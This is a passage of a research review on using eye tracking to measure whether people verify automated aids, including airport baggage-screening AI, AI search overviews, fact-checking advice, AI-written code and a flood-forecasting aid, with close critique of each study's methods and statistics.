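Huegli and colleagues tested what happens when a box draws attention to a harmless object while a weapon lies elsewhere in the bag. They recruited 112 working screeners from an international airport and analysed the results of 99. The simulated aid put boxes around 48 of 64 bombs, or 75%, and around 32 harmless objects. It was not designed to detect guns or knives, but the screeners had to find those too. The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups, which differed only in where the 32 false boxes appeared:

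| Group | Boxes in harmless bags | Boxes in bags with a gun | Boxes in bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Distraction | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Mixed | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Screeners in the distraction and mixed groups found significantly fewer knives than those in the false-alarm group, by about 8 percentage points. The differences were smaller for guns, which are easier to find. The distraction and false-alarm groups did not differ significantly in how many guns they found, but the mixed group found fewer than the false-alarm group.

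If a false box affects only the bag it appears in, the loss in those bags must be larger than 8 points. In the distraction group, 16 of the 32 knives shared a bag with a false box, so the loss in those bags would have to be about 16 points. In the mixed group, only eight knives did, so the loss would have to be about 32 points.

It isn't clear why a false box was twice as harmful in the mixed group. Huegli and his co-authors suggest that the distraction group learned to keep searching, because a false box in their bags always meant there was a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Screeners in the mixed group couldn't use this rule. The groups may also have differed slightly in skill, especially as the mixed group did worse on guns too. Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing how well the same screeners found knives in bags with and without a false box, provided the knives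 were equally difficult to find.

The groups took about the same time to respond, so any time a screener spent examining a false box would have left less time for the rest of the bag. Screeners may instead have looked at the knife but stopped considering new objects once they had dealt with the box. Researchers could use gaze data to distinguish these two explanations by sorting missed knives the way Kundel sorted missed lung nodules, and Huegli and colleagues recommend eye tracking for this purpose.

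Each bag in the experiment contained at most one real threat, so the experiment didn't test whether screeners miss a knife when the system has correctly boxed a bomb in the same bag. Missing the knife may be less dangerous in that case at an airport, because a screener who accepts the alarm sends the bag for further examination. A hand search would probably find the knife, but a test for traces of explosive would not. A knife is more likely to get through when the screener correctly dismisses a box around a harmless item and then passes the bag.

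### Letting screeners overrule the alarm

Most of the evidence on how to use these systems comes from studies of decisions and response times. Airports can let the screener judge each alarm on the screen or send every bag that triggers an alarm for further examination. Hättenschwiler and colleagues found in 2018 that automatically sending every such bag gave better results, according to *Research on the Use of Eye-Tracking in Marking Prohibited Items* (2025). Huegli and colleagues also recommend this approach.

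The researchers still want screeners to inspect every image, because their experiment showed the value of a human check. Screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, although the aid marked only 75%. Even if they accepted every bomb the aid marked, they must have found at least 60% of those it missed. But the experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether screeners would have found more of these missed bombs without the aid.

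The screeners may also have trusted the boxes more than they would at work. In the experiment, 48 of the 80 boxes marked real bombs. If ten in every 1,000 bags at an airport contained a bomb, including test images, and the software detected 80% of bombs and gave a false alarm for 10% of other bags, it would produce eight correct alarms and 99 false ones. Several studies have found that people begin to ignore alarms when most are false (the cry-wolf effect). A screener who has learned to dismiss boxes quickly might miss more bombs inside them but have more time to search for knives outside them.

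Giving screeners more information about the software's confidence doesn't always help. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave students an aid that showed either two messages, "Danger" and "Safe", or four, including two less certain ones. When the aid was right 90% of the time, students distinguished dangerous from harmless bags significantly better with two messages. With four, they did worse than the aid would have done alone. Only six students worked at each level of reliability, so the result needs repeating. Gaze data could show whether the uncertain messages made students search more or trust their own judgement more.

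### Working screeners and current scanners

No published study appears to report gaze results from working screeners using current automated detection, including on 3D scanners. In 2019, Chavaillaz and colleagues noted that few studies of any kind had examined automated aids for baggage screening. Some eye-tracking studies of professional screeners examine expertise rather than how screeners respond to an aid. *Detection of terrorist threats in air passenger luggage* (Liu, Gale and Song, 2010) compared screeners with untrained people searching 30 images, and *Visual Search in Airport-Security Screening* (Jin, Cai and Hong) compared screeners with students.

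In a field study closer to normal work, researchers at QUT, an Australian university, recorded video and eye movements from 39 professional screeners on the job at an international airport (QUT, 2024). The screeners changed the appearance of images and asked colleagues whether an object was a threat. A screener who appears to ignore part of an image may therefore have asked a colleague about it, which tracking only that screener's eyes would not show.

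CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) may provide the missing evidence. Automated prohibited item detection systems (APIDS) highlight weapons such as guns and knives. CASRA tracked the eyes of airport security officers as they screened cabin bags with and without such a system, partly to learn how long they fixate on threats. It promised to publish the findings after analysing the data. Fixation times on highlighted threats would show how officers handle correct alarms, but how they search for threats the system fails to highlight is a more important test of verification.

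3D scanners will make the analysis harder because screeners can rotate the image. The same point on the screen may show a hairdryer one moment and a knife the next. Researchers would have to record every rotation and recalculate the position of each area of interest, much as the Pittsburgh team did when physicians scrolled through a medical record.

Eye tracking might also correct a weakness in how airports assess screeners. When a screener stops a bag containing an artificial threat, the machine records a success even if the screener was worried about something else. *Research on the Use of Eye-Tracking in Marking Prohibited Items* describes a test in which ten screeners finishing their training marked the threats they saw. On average, the usual method credited each screener with about two of the 30 threats when they had marked another object. The same could happen if the automated system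 drew a box around a harmless object and the screener stopped the bag without noticing a knife in it. Huegli's team avoided this problem by requiring screeners to click on the threat.

The researchers who worked with the trainees hoped to use gaze instead of clicks, but their eye tracker was too inaccurate. Its average error at different points on the two screens ranged from 41 to 106 pixels, or roughly 1 to 2.5 cm, which is too large to tell whether someone was looking at a small blade or an object next to it.

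Some airports may soon stop showing screeners many of the bags. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reports that a European aviation body has certified an AI system on a 3D scanner for "alarm-only screening", in which screeners examine only the bags that trigger an alarm. Zhou tested a similar arrangement, in which the aid hid every bag it judged safe. At 90% reliability, the aid would hide three of the 30 dangerous bags in every 100. Screeners would never see those bags, so they could not catch the aid's mistakes, and eye tracking would have no gaze to record.

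## People checking AI-generated answers and code

People reading an AI-generated answer usually have to open a link to see the documents it is based on, whereas radiologists and baggage screeners have the raw data in front of them while they consider the AI's output. The reader's position is similar to alarm-only screening, in which software decides which bags a person sees.

The recommendation and its justification also appear together. Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant how much notice her landlord must give before raising the rent. It answers, "Your tenancy renews monthly, so your landlord must give you one month's notice." A citation number after the sentence links to a government page that lists the notice period as two months. The potassium screen had separate panels for the recommendation and the explanation, so the researcher could draw an area around each, but the tenant reads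 the reason and the conclusion in a single sentence, in about two seconds.

### Measures of reading

Researchers who study reading divide a text into regions, which can be words, clauses or sentences. First-pass time is how long a reader spends in a region between first entering it and first leaving it, in either direction. Rereading is any time the reader spends there later. Skipping means moving past a region without fixating on it. For an AI answer, researchers can also count looks at citations, meaning fixations on a link or source name, and separately record whether the reader opens the link.

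Suppose the tenant looks at the reason for 0.9 seconds and the conclusion for 1.1 seconds, goes back to the reason for 0.5 seconds, and closes the page without looking at the citation. The first two durations are first-pass times, the third is rereading time, and the citation counts as skipped.

Because the AI wrote both parts of the sentence, her look back was not an independent check, even though it resembles one. She may have confirmed that the conclusion follows from the reason, which it seems to. To discover the mistake, she would have had to open the government page and find the right line. To record that, researchers would need areas of interest on both pages and a log of which page was on the screen.

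Skipping the citation is harder to interpret. She may not have noticed the number, or she may have seen it from the corner of her eye and taken it as a sign that the answer was well sourced. The number is also much smaller than a row of the blood table, so only a very accurate tracker could detect a look at it.

### How often people open the cited sources

Clicks are easier to collect than gaze, and they show whether people open the source. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the March 2025 web browsing of 900 US adults. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary at the top of the results page. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages with an overview.

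They also clicked on ordinary results less often, in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an overview, compared with 16% without. The differences remained significant after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the query and for differences between people. But the data are observational, so the differences may have arisen because people who wanted only a quick answer asked the kinds of questions that produce overviews.

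The 1% is probably a little too low, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each overview and collected the overviews in April, when a source that someone clicked in March may no longer have been listed. Even so, people opened a cited source or an ordinary result directly from the page in only about 9% of visits. In the rest, they did something else, such as searching again or closing the browser.

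People may not have needed to open a source in the other 91% of visits. Someone who has forgotten the capital of Australia will probably recognise the right answer when they see it. A person can also see that a source is a government website and decide that's good enough without clicking on it. An eye tracker could show how often people look at source names this way on a desktop computer, where the page displays up to three sources beside the overview. On a phone, the page may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

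Looking at a source's name doesn't verify an AI's answer, because the name doesn't show whether the AI summarised the page correctly. Opening the page isn't enough either, since a reader might read only the first paragraph. Chapekis and colleagues did not examine whether the AI overviews were correct, so their figures don't show whether people who opened a source caught more mistakes.

### Checking facts with correct and incorrect advice

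In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 54 participants, most of them women under 25, each judge whether 12 claims were true or false. The evidence was shown on the same screen, which made checking easy. Participants got no AI advice on four of the claims, correct advice on four and incorrect advice on four. The researchers wrote a correct and an incorrect version of the advice for each claim and matched them in length and format.

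They drew three areas of interest: one around the claim and its evidence, one around the advice, and one around the panel where participants rated their confidence and mental load from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| | No AI | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental load | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Confidence | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Advice made participants more confident whether or not it was correct, but it did not significantly change how often they were right. Correct advice also reduced their mental load.

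Participants showed no sign of automation bias. They followed incorrect advice 18% of the time, which was also their error rate on those claims because there were only two possible answers. Their error rate was slightly higher (22%) when they had no advice. The experiment gave them unusually good reasons to be careful. Half of the advice was wrong, and after each claim with advice, the researchers asked whether the AI had been right. A tenant reading a chatbot's answer gets no such reminder and doesn't have the evidence beside it.

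Participants made the most fixations on the claim and evidence when they had no advice. With advice, they looked at the evidence more when the advice was incorrect than when it was correct. This is consistent with them checking the advice, because someone who notices that it conflicts with the evidence has a reason to reread the evidence. Correct and incorrect advice had the same length and format, so the difference probably doesn't come from the effort of reading the advice.

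### Whether gaze predicted the right decision

Sun and colleagues also trained seven kinds of machine-learning model to predict, from a participant's eye movements on each claim, whether the decision was correct. They tested every model on people who were not in its training data, which the alarm study of trust did not do.

They report that gaze predicted relatively reliably whether participants' decisions were correct, with about 79% accuracy. But participants were right about 79% of the time, so labelling every decision as correct, without using gaze data, would have been just as accurate. The Pittsburgh study of medical records had the same problem.

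A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct decision than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect prediction gives 1. The best of the seven models achieved these values from gaze alone:

| What the model predicted | No AI | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High mental load | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
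| High confidence | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Correct decision | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Even these figures overstate how well the models performed, because they come from the best of seven attempts. When the advice was incorrect, the values for correct decisions ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 across the models, so gaze did little to predict who would reject it. Each person had only four claims per condition, and participants followed incorrect advice only about 39 times in total, so the models had few examples of this mistake to learn from.

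Gaze was somewhat more informative about load and confidence, but its relation to them changed with the advice. The models detected high load better when participants had no advice than when they had correct advice. Sun and colleagues recommend giving the model information about the user's condition, including whether the advice is correct. Researchers can do this in an experiment, but outside the experiment, a system that could detect its own wrong advice could correct it without tracking the user's gaze.

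The measures also included looks at the rating panel, which were among the most useful for predicting confidence. The predictions may partly reflect how people's eyes move when they fill in a confidence scale, which someone reading an AI answer at home would not have on the screen.

Adding background information about each participant, such as their experience with AI and general trust in technology, raised the best AUC for mental load from 0.69 to 0.79 when the models used all the conditions together. The best AUC for correct decisions rose less, from 0.62 to 0.66. Background information alone gave 0.64, slightly more than gaze alone.

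### Health information with an AI label

In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied what people were told about who wrote answers to health questions. Forty participants each read 12 answers, and the researchers analysed the gaze of 38 of them. Human professionals had written some of the answers, and the language model GPT-4 had written the others. A line above each answer named its source as "Human Professionals" or "Artificial Intelligence", regardless of who had written it.

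Participants trusted answers with the human label more than those with the AI label, with average scores of 3.80 and 3.67 on a five-point scale. But they trusted the answers GPT-4 had actually written more than those the professionals had written, with averages of 3.85 and 3.62.

Participants' fixations on the AI label were shorter than those on the human label, although the size of this difference depended on who had actually written the answer. In a follow-up comparison, participants made more fixations on the text when it had the AI label. Sun and colleagues suggest that the AI label led readers to judge the answer more by its content than by its source. The evidence for this is weak, because the label had no significant effect on the number of fixations on the text in the main statistical model.

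People who looked longer at the source label also tended to trust the answer more. This is the opposite of the idea that people look less at what they trust, but readers don't look at a source label to catch a failure, as they would with a road or a pressure gauge. They may look at it because they consider it a good reason to believe the text.

Models trained on gaze data classified trust as high or low with up to 73% accuracy for people not in the training data, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, the trust questionnaire was on the screen beside the answer, and participants who trusted an answer less fixated more often on the questionnaire. As in the fact-checking experiment, the models' accuracy may come partly from gaze recorded while people filled in the questionnaire.

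The study can't show whether an AI label helps readers catch mistakes, because two researchers had already compared GPT-4's answers with the professionals' answers and kept only those they both approved. Participants also had no source to check against, so even careful readers could compare the answers only with what they already knew.

### Switching back and forth as a sign of doubt

People may look back and forth between two things to decide which they prefer, so not every eye movement between them is a check. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with nothing to verify. Thirty people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images, chose the image in each pair that they preferred for a written prompt, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. AI developers use choices like these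 to train their systems.

Participants switched between the images 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low, 0.34 times when it was medium and 0.31 times when it was high. Because these are rates, longer decision times on hard choices can't alone explain the difference. A model using only the number of switches identified high-confidence decisions with 66% accuracy in people who were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing that confidence was not high.

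The difference is too small to be much use for judging confidence in a single decision. If every decision took 11 seconds, the average in the experiment, and the switches came at random moments, participants would make five or more switches in about 41% of low-confidence decisions and 26% of high-confidence ones. Because they reported high confidence almost three times as often as low confidence, a system that treated five or more switches as a sign of doubt would flag about seven high-confidence decisions for every four low-confidence ones.

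Participants also shifted their gaze toward the image they were about to choose. They looked at both images equally until about a second before they pressed the key, and by the time they pressed it, they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time. If the same happens when people consider AI advice, a last look at the recommendation may mean they have already decided to accept it.

These results suggest that people may also cross-check because they are unsure. Ben, who made seven cross-checks on the potassium screen, could have been unsure what to do and looked back and forth between the recommendation and the table without learning anything new. The same could be true of the dentists who kept switching between the AI's list and the X-ray.

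Doubt often leads people to check, so doubt and verification tend to occur together. But someone who switches their gaze back and forth seven times and then accepts the wrong advice may have stayed unsure and deferred to the software. To separate the two, researchers could compare how often people switch when the advice is correct and when it is wrong. Verification should improve decisions when the advice is wrong, while doubt alone might make people switch just as often without helping them choose.

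### Repairing code that an AI wrote

Programmers can check AI output in ways that readers of an answer usually can't. They can compare the code with the written prompt that produced it and run the program to see what it does.

In an early study of how people check AI-generated code, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java projects. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written parts of each project, and the researchers had chosen prompts that led it to make mistakes, such as giving a lion feathers. The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code, and 11 of the other 14 did not realise it.

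Participants often looked back and forth between the code and the comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores. Most of the comments were the prompts, so participants may have been checking whether the code did what the prompt had asked. Some said in interviews that they did this. But one complained that switching between the instructions and the code was "annoying and challenging", so some of the switching may reflect difficulty rather than checking.

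Participants also ran the program about 7.5 times per task. An eye tracker that recorded only how long they looked at the code would miss these checks. A programmer who glances at a function, runs it and sees the wrong output has found the mistake with very little reading.

The participants who knew that an AI had written the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group. They also spent more time fixating (254 seconds per task, compared with 207). The longer inspection may have helped them, but so may Copilot, which they tended to use more while making repairs.

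Tang and colleagues conclude that the informed group paid more attention to the prompts relative to the code, but their figures imply the opposite. They report a ratio of time on code to time on comments of 0.233 for the informed group and 0.179 for the other group, which would mean the informed group spent relatively more time on the code. Both groups would also have spent more than four times as long on the comments as on the code, which is hard to believe of people repairing software. They may have inverted the ratio, in which case their conclusion would hold.

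Either way, the ratio barely predicted who fixed the bugs. Its correlation with success was 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation and could be due to chance.

People may also look differently at any code they didn't write. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked the eyes of 37 developers who fixed bugs in a large open-source project with help from either a peer or Copilot. This comparison could help separate the effect of AI from the effect of having a helper.

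### Reviewing code with an AI label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 people who worked with software professionally. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but two of the files contained passages labelled as written by a fictional AI tool. Every passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could compare how people looked at the same code with and without it.

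Participants spent longer on code with the label. The increase was 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line passage, about 5 seconds (33%) for a complicated six-line passage, and negligible for very short passages.

The mention of AI may not fully explain the label's effect. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole passage. Unlabeled code had no prompt or highlighting, so participants may have looked longer at labeled code because it was highlighted or because they could compare it with the prompt. Researchers could test this by highlighting some passages in the same way and attributing them to a colleague, with a description of what the colleague had been asked to write.

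In the interviews, fourteen participants said they had used the prompt. Seven treated it as documentation that helped them understand the code, five as a requirement that the code had to meet, and two as both. Those who treated it as a requirement moved their gaze repeatedly between the prompt and the code. It is reasonable to describe this switching as verification because the participants explained what they were doing.

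But code can match its prompt and still contain a mistake. One of the prompts asked for a formula to convert Celsius to kelvin. The function below it correctly added 273.15, but its description gave the output unit as Fahrenheit. A reviewer who compared only the prompt and the formula would have missed the error.

Many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants took more time but were no more thorough, because the average length of their saccades did not change. The researchers treat short saccades as a sign of careful, line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of scanning.

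This conclusion depends on how reviewers spent the extra time. Suppose a reviewer reads a function in 25 seconds, then rereads the difficult parts for another 15. If her eyes move in steps of the same size both times, the average saccade length won't change, even though she has read those parts twice. Measuring first-pass time and rereading time separately would show whether this happened. Long looks can also mean that code is hard to read. *GazeCopilot* (2025) applies this idea in an assistant that uses gaze to select which code to make clearer.

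It is also unclear whether the extra time helped. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Chandrika and others in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. But finding a bug can make someone keep looking at it, just as an air traffic controller who notices a conflict may keep looking at the two aircraft. Khojah's team planted faults in every file but did not score how many each participant found, and it told participants beforehand that it would not assess their performance. The participants wrote review comments, so the researchers could still count the faults each one reported and test whether those who compared the code with the prompt found more.

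## Weather forecasters tested on what they had seen

To validate a gaze measure, researchers must compare it with another record of what people noticed or did, such as the number of code faults each of Khojah's reviewers reported. In *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting*, Argyle, Gourley and colleagues (2020) compared professional forecasters' eye movements with their answers to questions about the maps they had just been looking at.

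The questions tested situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A forecaster with good situation awareness knows where heavy rain has fallen, which areas are flooding and which are likely to flood soon.

### Eighteen forecasters and four maps

The 18 forecasters worked for the US National Weather Service and had an average of 19 years' experience. They looked for areas at risk of flash flooding in three real episodes from 2015. Each episode had two parts, and an automated aid was available in only one of them. The screen showed four maps, and the researchers drew an area of interest around each:

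- The radar map showed rain and storms.
- The rarity map showed how many years usually pass between rainfalls as heavy as the current one.
- The ratio map compared the rainfall with the amount expected to cause flooding. Where the ratio was above 1.0, streams might be full to their banks.
- The streamflow map showed a simulation of water flowing over the land.

The aid drew a white outline around any area of at least 10 square kilometres where the ratio was 1.0 or more throughout. The outlines appeared on the streamflow map, so a forecaster could check one by finding the same place on the ratio map.

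After each part, the forecasters answered questions from memory about past, present and expected conditions. They answered many of these by clicking on a blank map, and scored higher the closer they clicked to the right places. Scores averaged 0.34 with the aid and 0.33 without it, so the aid made no detectable difference to what they knew.

The aid did affect the forecasters' gaze. With it, they made an average of 148 fixations per map, compared with 123 without it, and spent a larger share of their viewing time on the streamflow map, where the outlines appeared. This suggests that they looked at the outlines, but it doesn't show whether they checked them.

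Argyle and colleagues also counted eye movements between each pair of maps and found no significant difference between the two conditions, but their test probably couldn't have found one. Four maps make six pairs, and the researchers expressed each pair's eye movements as a share of the total. These six shares add up to 100%, so they average 16.7% wherever the forecasters look. The published averages are 17% in both conditions, with a p-value of exactly 1, as one would expect if the researchers compared these two averages. The forecasters may therefore have cross-checked the outlines against the ratio map more often than the result suggests, or hardly at all.

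### A weak link between gaze and answers

The researchers then built a statistical model to predict the forecasters' scores from their gaze. Viewing time on the rarity map was the only gaze measure significantly related to the score. Ten more seconds of viewing was associated with a score about 0.02 higher.

Argyle and colleagues conclude that eye tracking can help estimate situation awareness, but their evidence is thin. The model accounted for 28% of the variation in scores, after adjustment for its number of predictors, and much of that came from the choice of episode. Forecasters scored 0.14 higher, or about one standard deviation, on the New Jersey flood than on the model's comparison episode. The published statistics also imply that the model used only 43 of the 108 recordings that 18 forecasters should have produced.

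The result for the rarity map was barely significant (p = 0.049). The researchers recorded viewing time, fixation count and time to first look for each map, which gave them at least 12 gaze measures to choose from. If 12 independent measures were all unrelated to the score, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would appear significant.

Even if this result were reliable, it would not validate a measure of whether forecasters checked the aid. The rarity map contained neither the aid's outlines nor the ratios behind them. The questions were also about the weather, not the aid, so a forecaster could answer them well from the radar map without checking any of the outlines.

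### What recall questions miss

A forecaster might compare an outline with the ratio map, dismiss the outline, and be unable to place it on a blank map five minutes later. A recall test would miss this check even though it served its purpose. de Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, list this reliance on memory among six problems with stopping a task to ask questions. Another is that people leave information on the screen so they don't have to remember it. In a planning experiment they cite, scores on recall questions fell as teams got richer communication tools, perhaps because the tools stored the information for them.

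De Winter and colleagues compared gaze with recall by having 86 students watch six dials and press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a line. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and the students drew where the pointers had been. They put 58% of the pointers on the correct side of the line, when guessing would have given 50%.

Students who more often looked at a dial as its pointer crossed the line also caught more crossings, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between the drawings and crossings caught was only 0.20. The students also had to say which pointer had crossed last, and their answers did not correlate significantly with how well they had watched the dials. A researcher who judged the gaze measure against that question would have rejected it, even though it was closely related to performance.

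The dials moved at random, which made them hard to remember. Forecasters can organise what they see into a story, such as a storm moving up a valley, so their recall is probably better. But even a forecaster with an excellent memory may not bother to memorise an outline that turned out to be wrong.

People find it easier to say whether they saw something than where it was, but asking whether they saw it introduces false memories. In *Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking*, participants saw popular homepages for seven seconds each and then said whether they had noticed certain elements. In about 10% of all responses, they said they had definitely noticed an element on which the tracker recorded no fixation. They also answered questions about elements that had never been on the page, and in 27% of those cases they said they had definitely seen them. Some may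 have remembered the real element in the same place, or an earlier visit to the website.

### Thinking aloud during or after the task

Researchers can instead ask people to say what they are thinking as they work. A forecaster who says "the ratio is only 0.6 there, so I'm ignoring that outline" has checked it. But a forecaster who has to explain every decision may check outlines they would otherwise have accepted without checking.

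Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, measured how much thinking aloud changes performance. Twenty-four students solved four kinds of problem, sometimes silently and sometimes while thinking aloud. Talking raised their accuracy at choosing the better of two gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered their accuracy at mental addition by 14 points. It also made them 44% slower at anagrams. With the gambles, the students may have tried harder because someone was listening. Only six students did each task in each condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Researchers can't simply correct for the effects, because they go in opposite directions.

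Talking afterwards doesn't fully solve this problem. When students worked silently but had to report their thoughts after each problem, their accuracy still changed on some tasks, mostly in the same direction as when they talked while working. Knowing they would have to report may have changed how they worked. People also forget what they were thinking. When Russo and colleagues showed students only their own answers and asked what they had been thinking, the students made 25% to 74% fewer statements than those who had talked while working. Students made more statements when shown the original problem, but the researchers suspected that they were partly working out what they must have thought.

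A recording of the session can also help people remember. Guan, Lee, Cuddihy and Ramey (2006) had people use a piece of software, then played back a video of the screen and asked them to comment on it. *Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking* describes the experiment and reports that the eye tracker usually confirmed that people had looked at the things they mentioned. But 47% of the time, people did not mention things they had looked at. So a forecaster who mentions the ratio map probably looked at it, but one who doesn't mention it may have looked at it too.

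Guan's team used gaze to test the comments. Researchers can't also use those comments to validate gaze, because a mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Ratings have a similar weakness. The physicians in Nagendran's study made no more fixations on the explanations they rated as useful, and neither the ratings nor the fixations show whether they checked the advice.

### Planted errors

The most direct test of whether people check an aid is to make it wrong and see who notices. In the forecasting experiment, the researchers could have outlined an area where the ratio was only 0.6. A forecaster who looked at that area on the ratio map and then rejected the outline would very probably have verified it. The researchers could also have left an area with a ratio of 1.5 without an outline, to test for omission errors.

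Planted errors have to be rare, or people will stop trusting the aid, as the controllers did after the first missed conflict. The flight simulator scenario in van Dijk, van de Merwe and Zon (2009) contained a single fault, an airspeed discrepancy that grew slowly while the researchers watched whether and how pilots detected it. This gives only one success or failure per crew, and a slow fault has no obvious moment at which to start counting looks. The students who watched dials each faced about 600 crossings, but they had no aid to lose trust in.

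### Scoring a look as a detector

With planted errors, researchers can score a gaze measure in the same way as a medical test. Suppose 200 forecasters each see one wrong outline. The researchers record whether each forecaster looked at the matching place on the ratio map before deciding, and whether the forecaster rejected the outline:

| | Caught the error | Missed the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
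| Looked | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Did not look | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Of the 120 people who looked, 48 (40%) caught the error, and those 48 made up 96% of the 50 who caught it. The percentages differ because the first divides the 48 by everyone who looked and the second by everyone who caught the error. The gap is large whenever many people look and few catch the error, as happened with the pilots and the VNAV ALT label.

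Reporting only the 96% would make looking seem almost the same as catching the error, while reporting only the 40% would make looking seem a poor guide. Neither percentage is enough to show that gaze distinguishes those who caught the error from those who missed it. The researcher also needs to know how many of those who missed it had looked, which here is 72 out of 150, or 48%.

Suppose the researcher had drawn the area of interest around the whole ratio map. Nearly everyone glances at it at some point, so the table might become:

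| | Caught the error | Missed the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked | 48 | 144 | 192 |
| Did not look | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

It is still true that 96% of those who caught the error had looked, but so had 96% of those who missed it. Knowing whether someone looked therefore no longer helps predict whether they caught the error.

A stricter definition of a look has the opposite effect. In the original example, suppose researchers count only looks of at least half a second, which removes 8 of the 48 successful looks and 40 of the 72 unsuccessful ones. The share of lookers who caught the error rises from 40% to 56%, but the share of people who caught it and are counted as having looked falls from 96% to 80% of all those who caught it. Researchers should set this cut-off in advance, as they should the size of an area of interest.

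The experiment with the dials provides a real table with far more events:

| | Pressed the space bar | Did not press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the dial | 20,839 | 13,445 | 34,284 |
| Did not look | 5,208 | 13,135 | 18,343 |
| Total | 26,047 | 26,580 | 52,627 |

Students caught 61% of the crossings they looked at. They had looked at 80% of the crossings they caught and 51% of those they missed, so whether they had looked only partly distinguished catches from misses.

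Students may have seen some of the 5,208 crossings they caught without a look from the corner of their eye. Other catches were probably responses to different dials, because a press of the space bar within half a second of a crossing counted as a catch whichever dial the student meant, and a pointer crossed its line about once a second. Researchers who plant errors can avoid this problem by having people mark each error they find, as Huegli's baggage screeners did.

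The correlation between looking and catching was 0.31 for single crossings and 0.78 when each student's crossings were averaged. Averaging over hundreds of crossings removes most of the luck from each student's result. A study with one planted error per person can't average this way, so it needs many people. With the proportions in the first table, researchers would need about 154 forecasters to estimate the 40% to within 10 percentage points. With 18 forecasters, the margin would be about 29 points.

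### Engaged looks and empty ones

Seventy-two of the imaginary forecasters looked at the right place but still missed the error. Some may have been thinking about something else. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites estimates that people's minds wander between 24% and 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that people who trust an automated system may free up attention and then use it for unrelated thoughts, but add that the mind-wandering could come before the trust.

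Eye trackers also record blinks, pupil size and the length of fixations, and some researchers hope these signals will reveal when someone is looking at something without taking it in. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 12 volunteers who supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. When the autopilot made a large change to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, participants had to judge whether it had followed a simple rule. The gap between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers assumed that people would disengage from the task during long gaps and that their vigilance, or alertness, would fall over the session.

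They analysed the four seconds before each change, when there was nothing new to see. The two conditions had different effects:

| | After a longer gap | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Saccades | Fewer | No clear change |
| Fixations | Fewer and longer | Shorter |
| Blinks | Slightly fewer | More and longer |

The published estimates imply that participants made about 10% fewer saccades after the longest gap than after the shortest, and that their fixations were about 13% longer on average. Blinks rose by more than 60% from the start to the end of the session. Ficarella and colleagues suggest that the shorter fixations late in the session reflect less sustained processing, but they measured total fixation time in each four-second period, and more blinking leaves less time to fixate.

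Participants took about a quarter of a second longer to respond after the longest gaps, but their judgements were no less accurate, so it is doubtful that the pattern identifies people who fail to check. The researchers also excluded the roughly 10% of changes to which participants gave no response. These may include changes that participants overlooked, which are the most interesting cases for research on verification.

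The signals also did little to predict individual responses. The researchers trained a model for each participant to tell slow responses from fast ones, using eye data from just before the change. The best accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models used pupil size, but the researchers did not analyse it separately, so the study can't show whether pupil size indicates disengagement. On a weather display, pupils would also react to the changing brightness of the maps.

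Another reason fixation length is ambiguous is that longer looks went with better memory of the instruments in Diez's small experiment with pilots, while longer fixations went with slower responses in this one. A forecaster who stares at the edge of an outline for a full second could be comparing it carefully with the ratio map or thinking about something else.

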